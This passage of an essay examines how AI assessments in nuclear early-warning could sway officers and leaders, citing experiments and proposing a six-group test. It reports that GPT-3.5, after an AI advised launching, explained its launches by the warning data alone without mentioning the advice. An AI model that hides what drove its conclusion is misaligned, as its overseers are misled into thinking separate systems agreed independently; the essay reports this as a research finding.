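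Experiments on the public therefore probably overstate how often a radar officer would accept a wrong output during routine work. They may be a better guide to how a president would respond, since presidents have little practice in judging missile alarms and no one has practice in judging a real nuclear attack.

Having several people check a warning helps only if they look at the evidence separately. If three officers working separately each had the cadets' 8 per cent chance of accepting a wrong AI assessment, all three would accept it about once in 2,000 cases (0.08³). If the second and third officers read only the first officer's summary, the chance could stay close to 8 per cent.

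### Deferring to a machine and believing it

In an article for AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer argues that leaders would never hand over the gravest decision of their lives to a machine, and would not blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. He also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time.

Tao's study suggests that what people say about trust may not reliably predict what they do under pressure. But its participants were not national leaders, and nobody would have died if they were wrong. A real president might examine the evidence much more carefully and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. However, a real crisis would also bring more stress, thousands of indicators instead of 25, and perhaps years of good experience with the system. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

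Singer's claim is probably right when a leader's judgement openly conflicts with a machine's recommendation. It is much less reassuring about the facts behind that judgement, because a leader who never consults an AI can still be misled by a briefing that relies on one.

Tao's results show how this could happen. People with a reliable AI raised their own estimates of the danger and launched more often. Across the experiment, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent. The AI's estimate was 67 per cent, so anyone who believed it had a reason to launch even without the recommendation. Because the AI always gave an estimate and a recommendation together, the experiment cannot show which of them had the effect.

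Time pressure makes the first account of events more influential. Singer notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its early days and were later dropped. If AI writes the first summary and leaders have only minutes to decide, there may be no time for anyone to correct it.

Using a second AI to check the first may not help. Tao also ran the experiment on two old language models. Without AI advice, GPT-3.5 never launched in the fifth crisis, but it launched in nine of ten runs after a reliable AI recommended launching. In five of those nine runs, its explanation for launching cited the warning data but not the advice. An officer reading that explanation would think the two systems had reached the same conclusion independently, when one had copied the other.

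### An experiment that would settle more of this

Medical research offers an experimental design that separates information from recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through 12 medical emergencies under time pressure. They had no AI support in three, AI-organised information in three, and both information and recommendations in six. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time.

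A nuclear version could present the same false alarm to six groups of officers and former officials:

| What the group receives | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Sensor data only | How often people launch without advice |
| Sensor data and a false assessment from human staff | Trust in any adviser |
| Sensor data and the same assessment from an AI | Belief in a machine's account of the facts |
| Sensor data and an AI recommendation to strike | Deference to a machine |
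| Sensor data, the AI assessment and the recommendation | Whether the two reinforce each other |
| The AI assessment without the sensor data | What happens when nobody can check |

If Singer is right, the recommendation alone should make little difference. If the false assessment alone made many more people launch, a rule that AI must never recommend a strike would leave most of the danger in place. Giving leaders direct access to the sensor data would then matter more, and results from the last group would show how much more. The experiment should also include real attacks, to test whether people who resist false alarms miss real ones. Participants should see a long run of accurate AI reports before the first error.

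The main obstacle is finding enough people. The experiment would need about 50 participants per group, or 300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Tao's, an increase from about 9 to 31 per cent. If the true increase were only from 9 to 15 per cent, it would need about 450 per group, or 2,700 in all. Academics would struggle to recruit that many officers, but a government could collect the data over several years by adding these conditions to the exercises it already holds.
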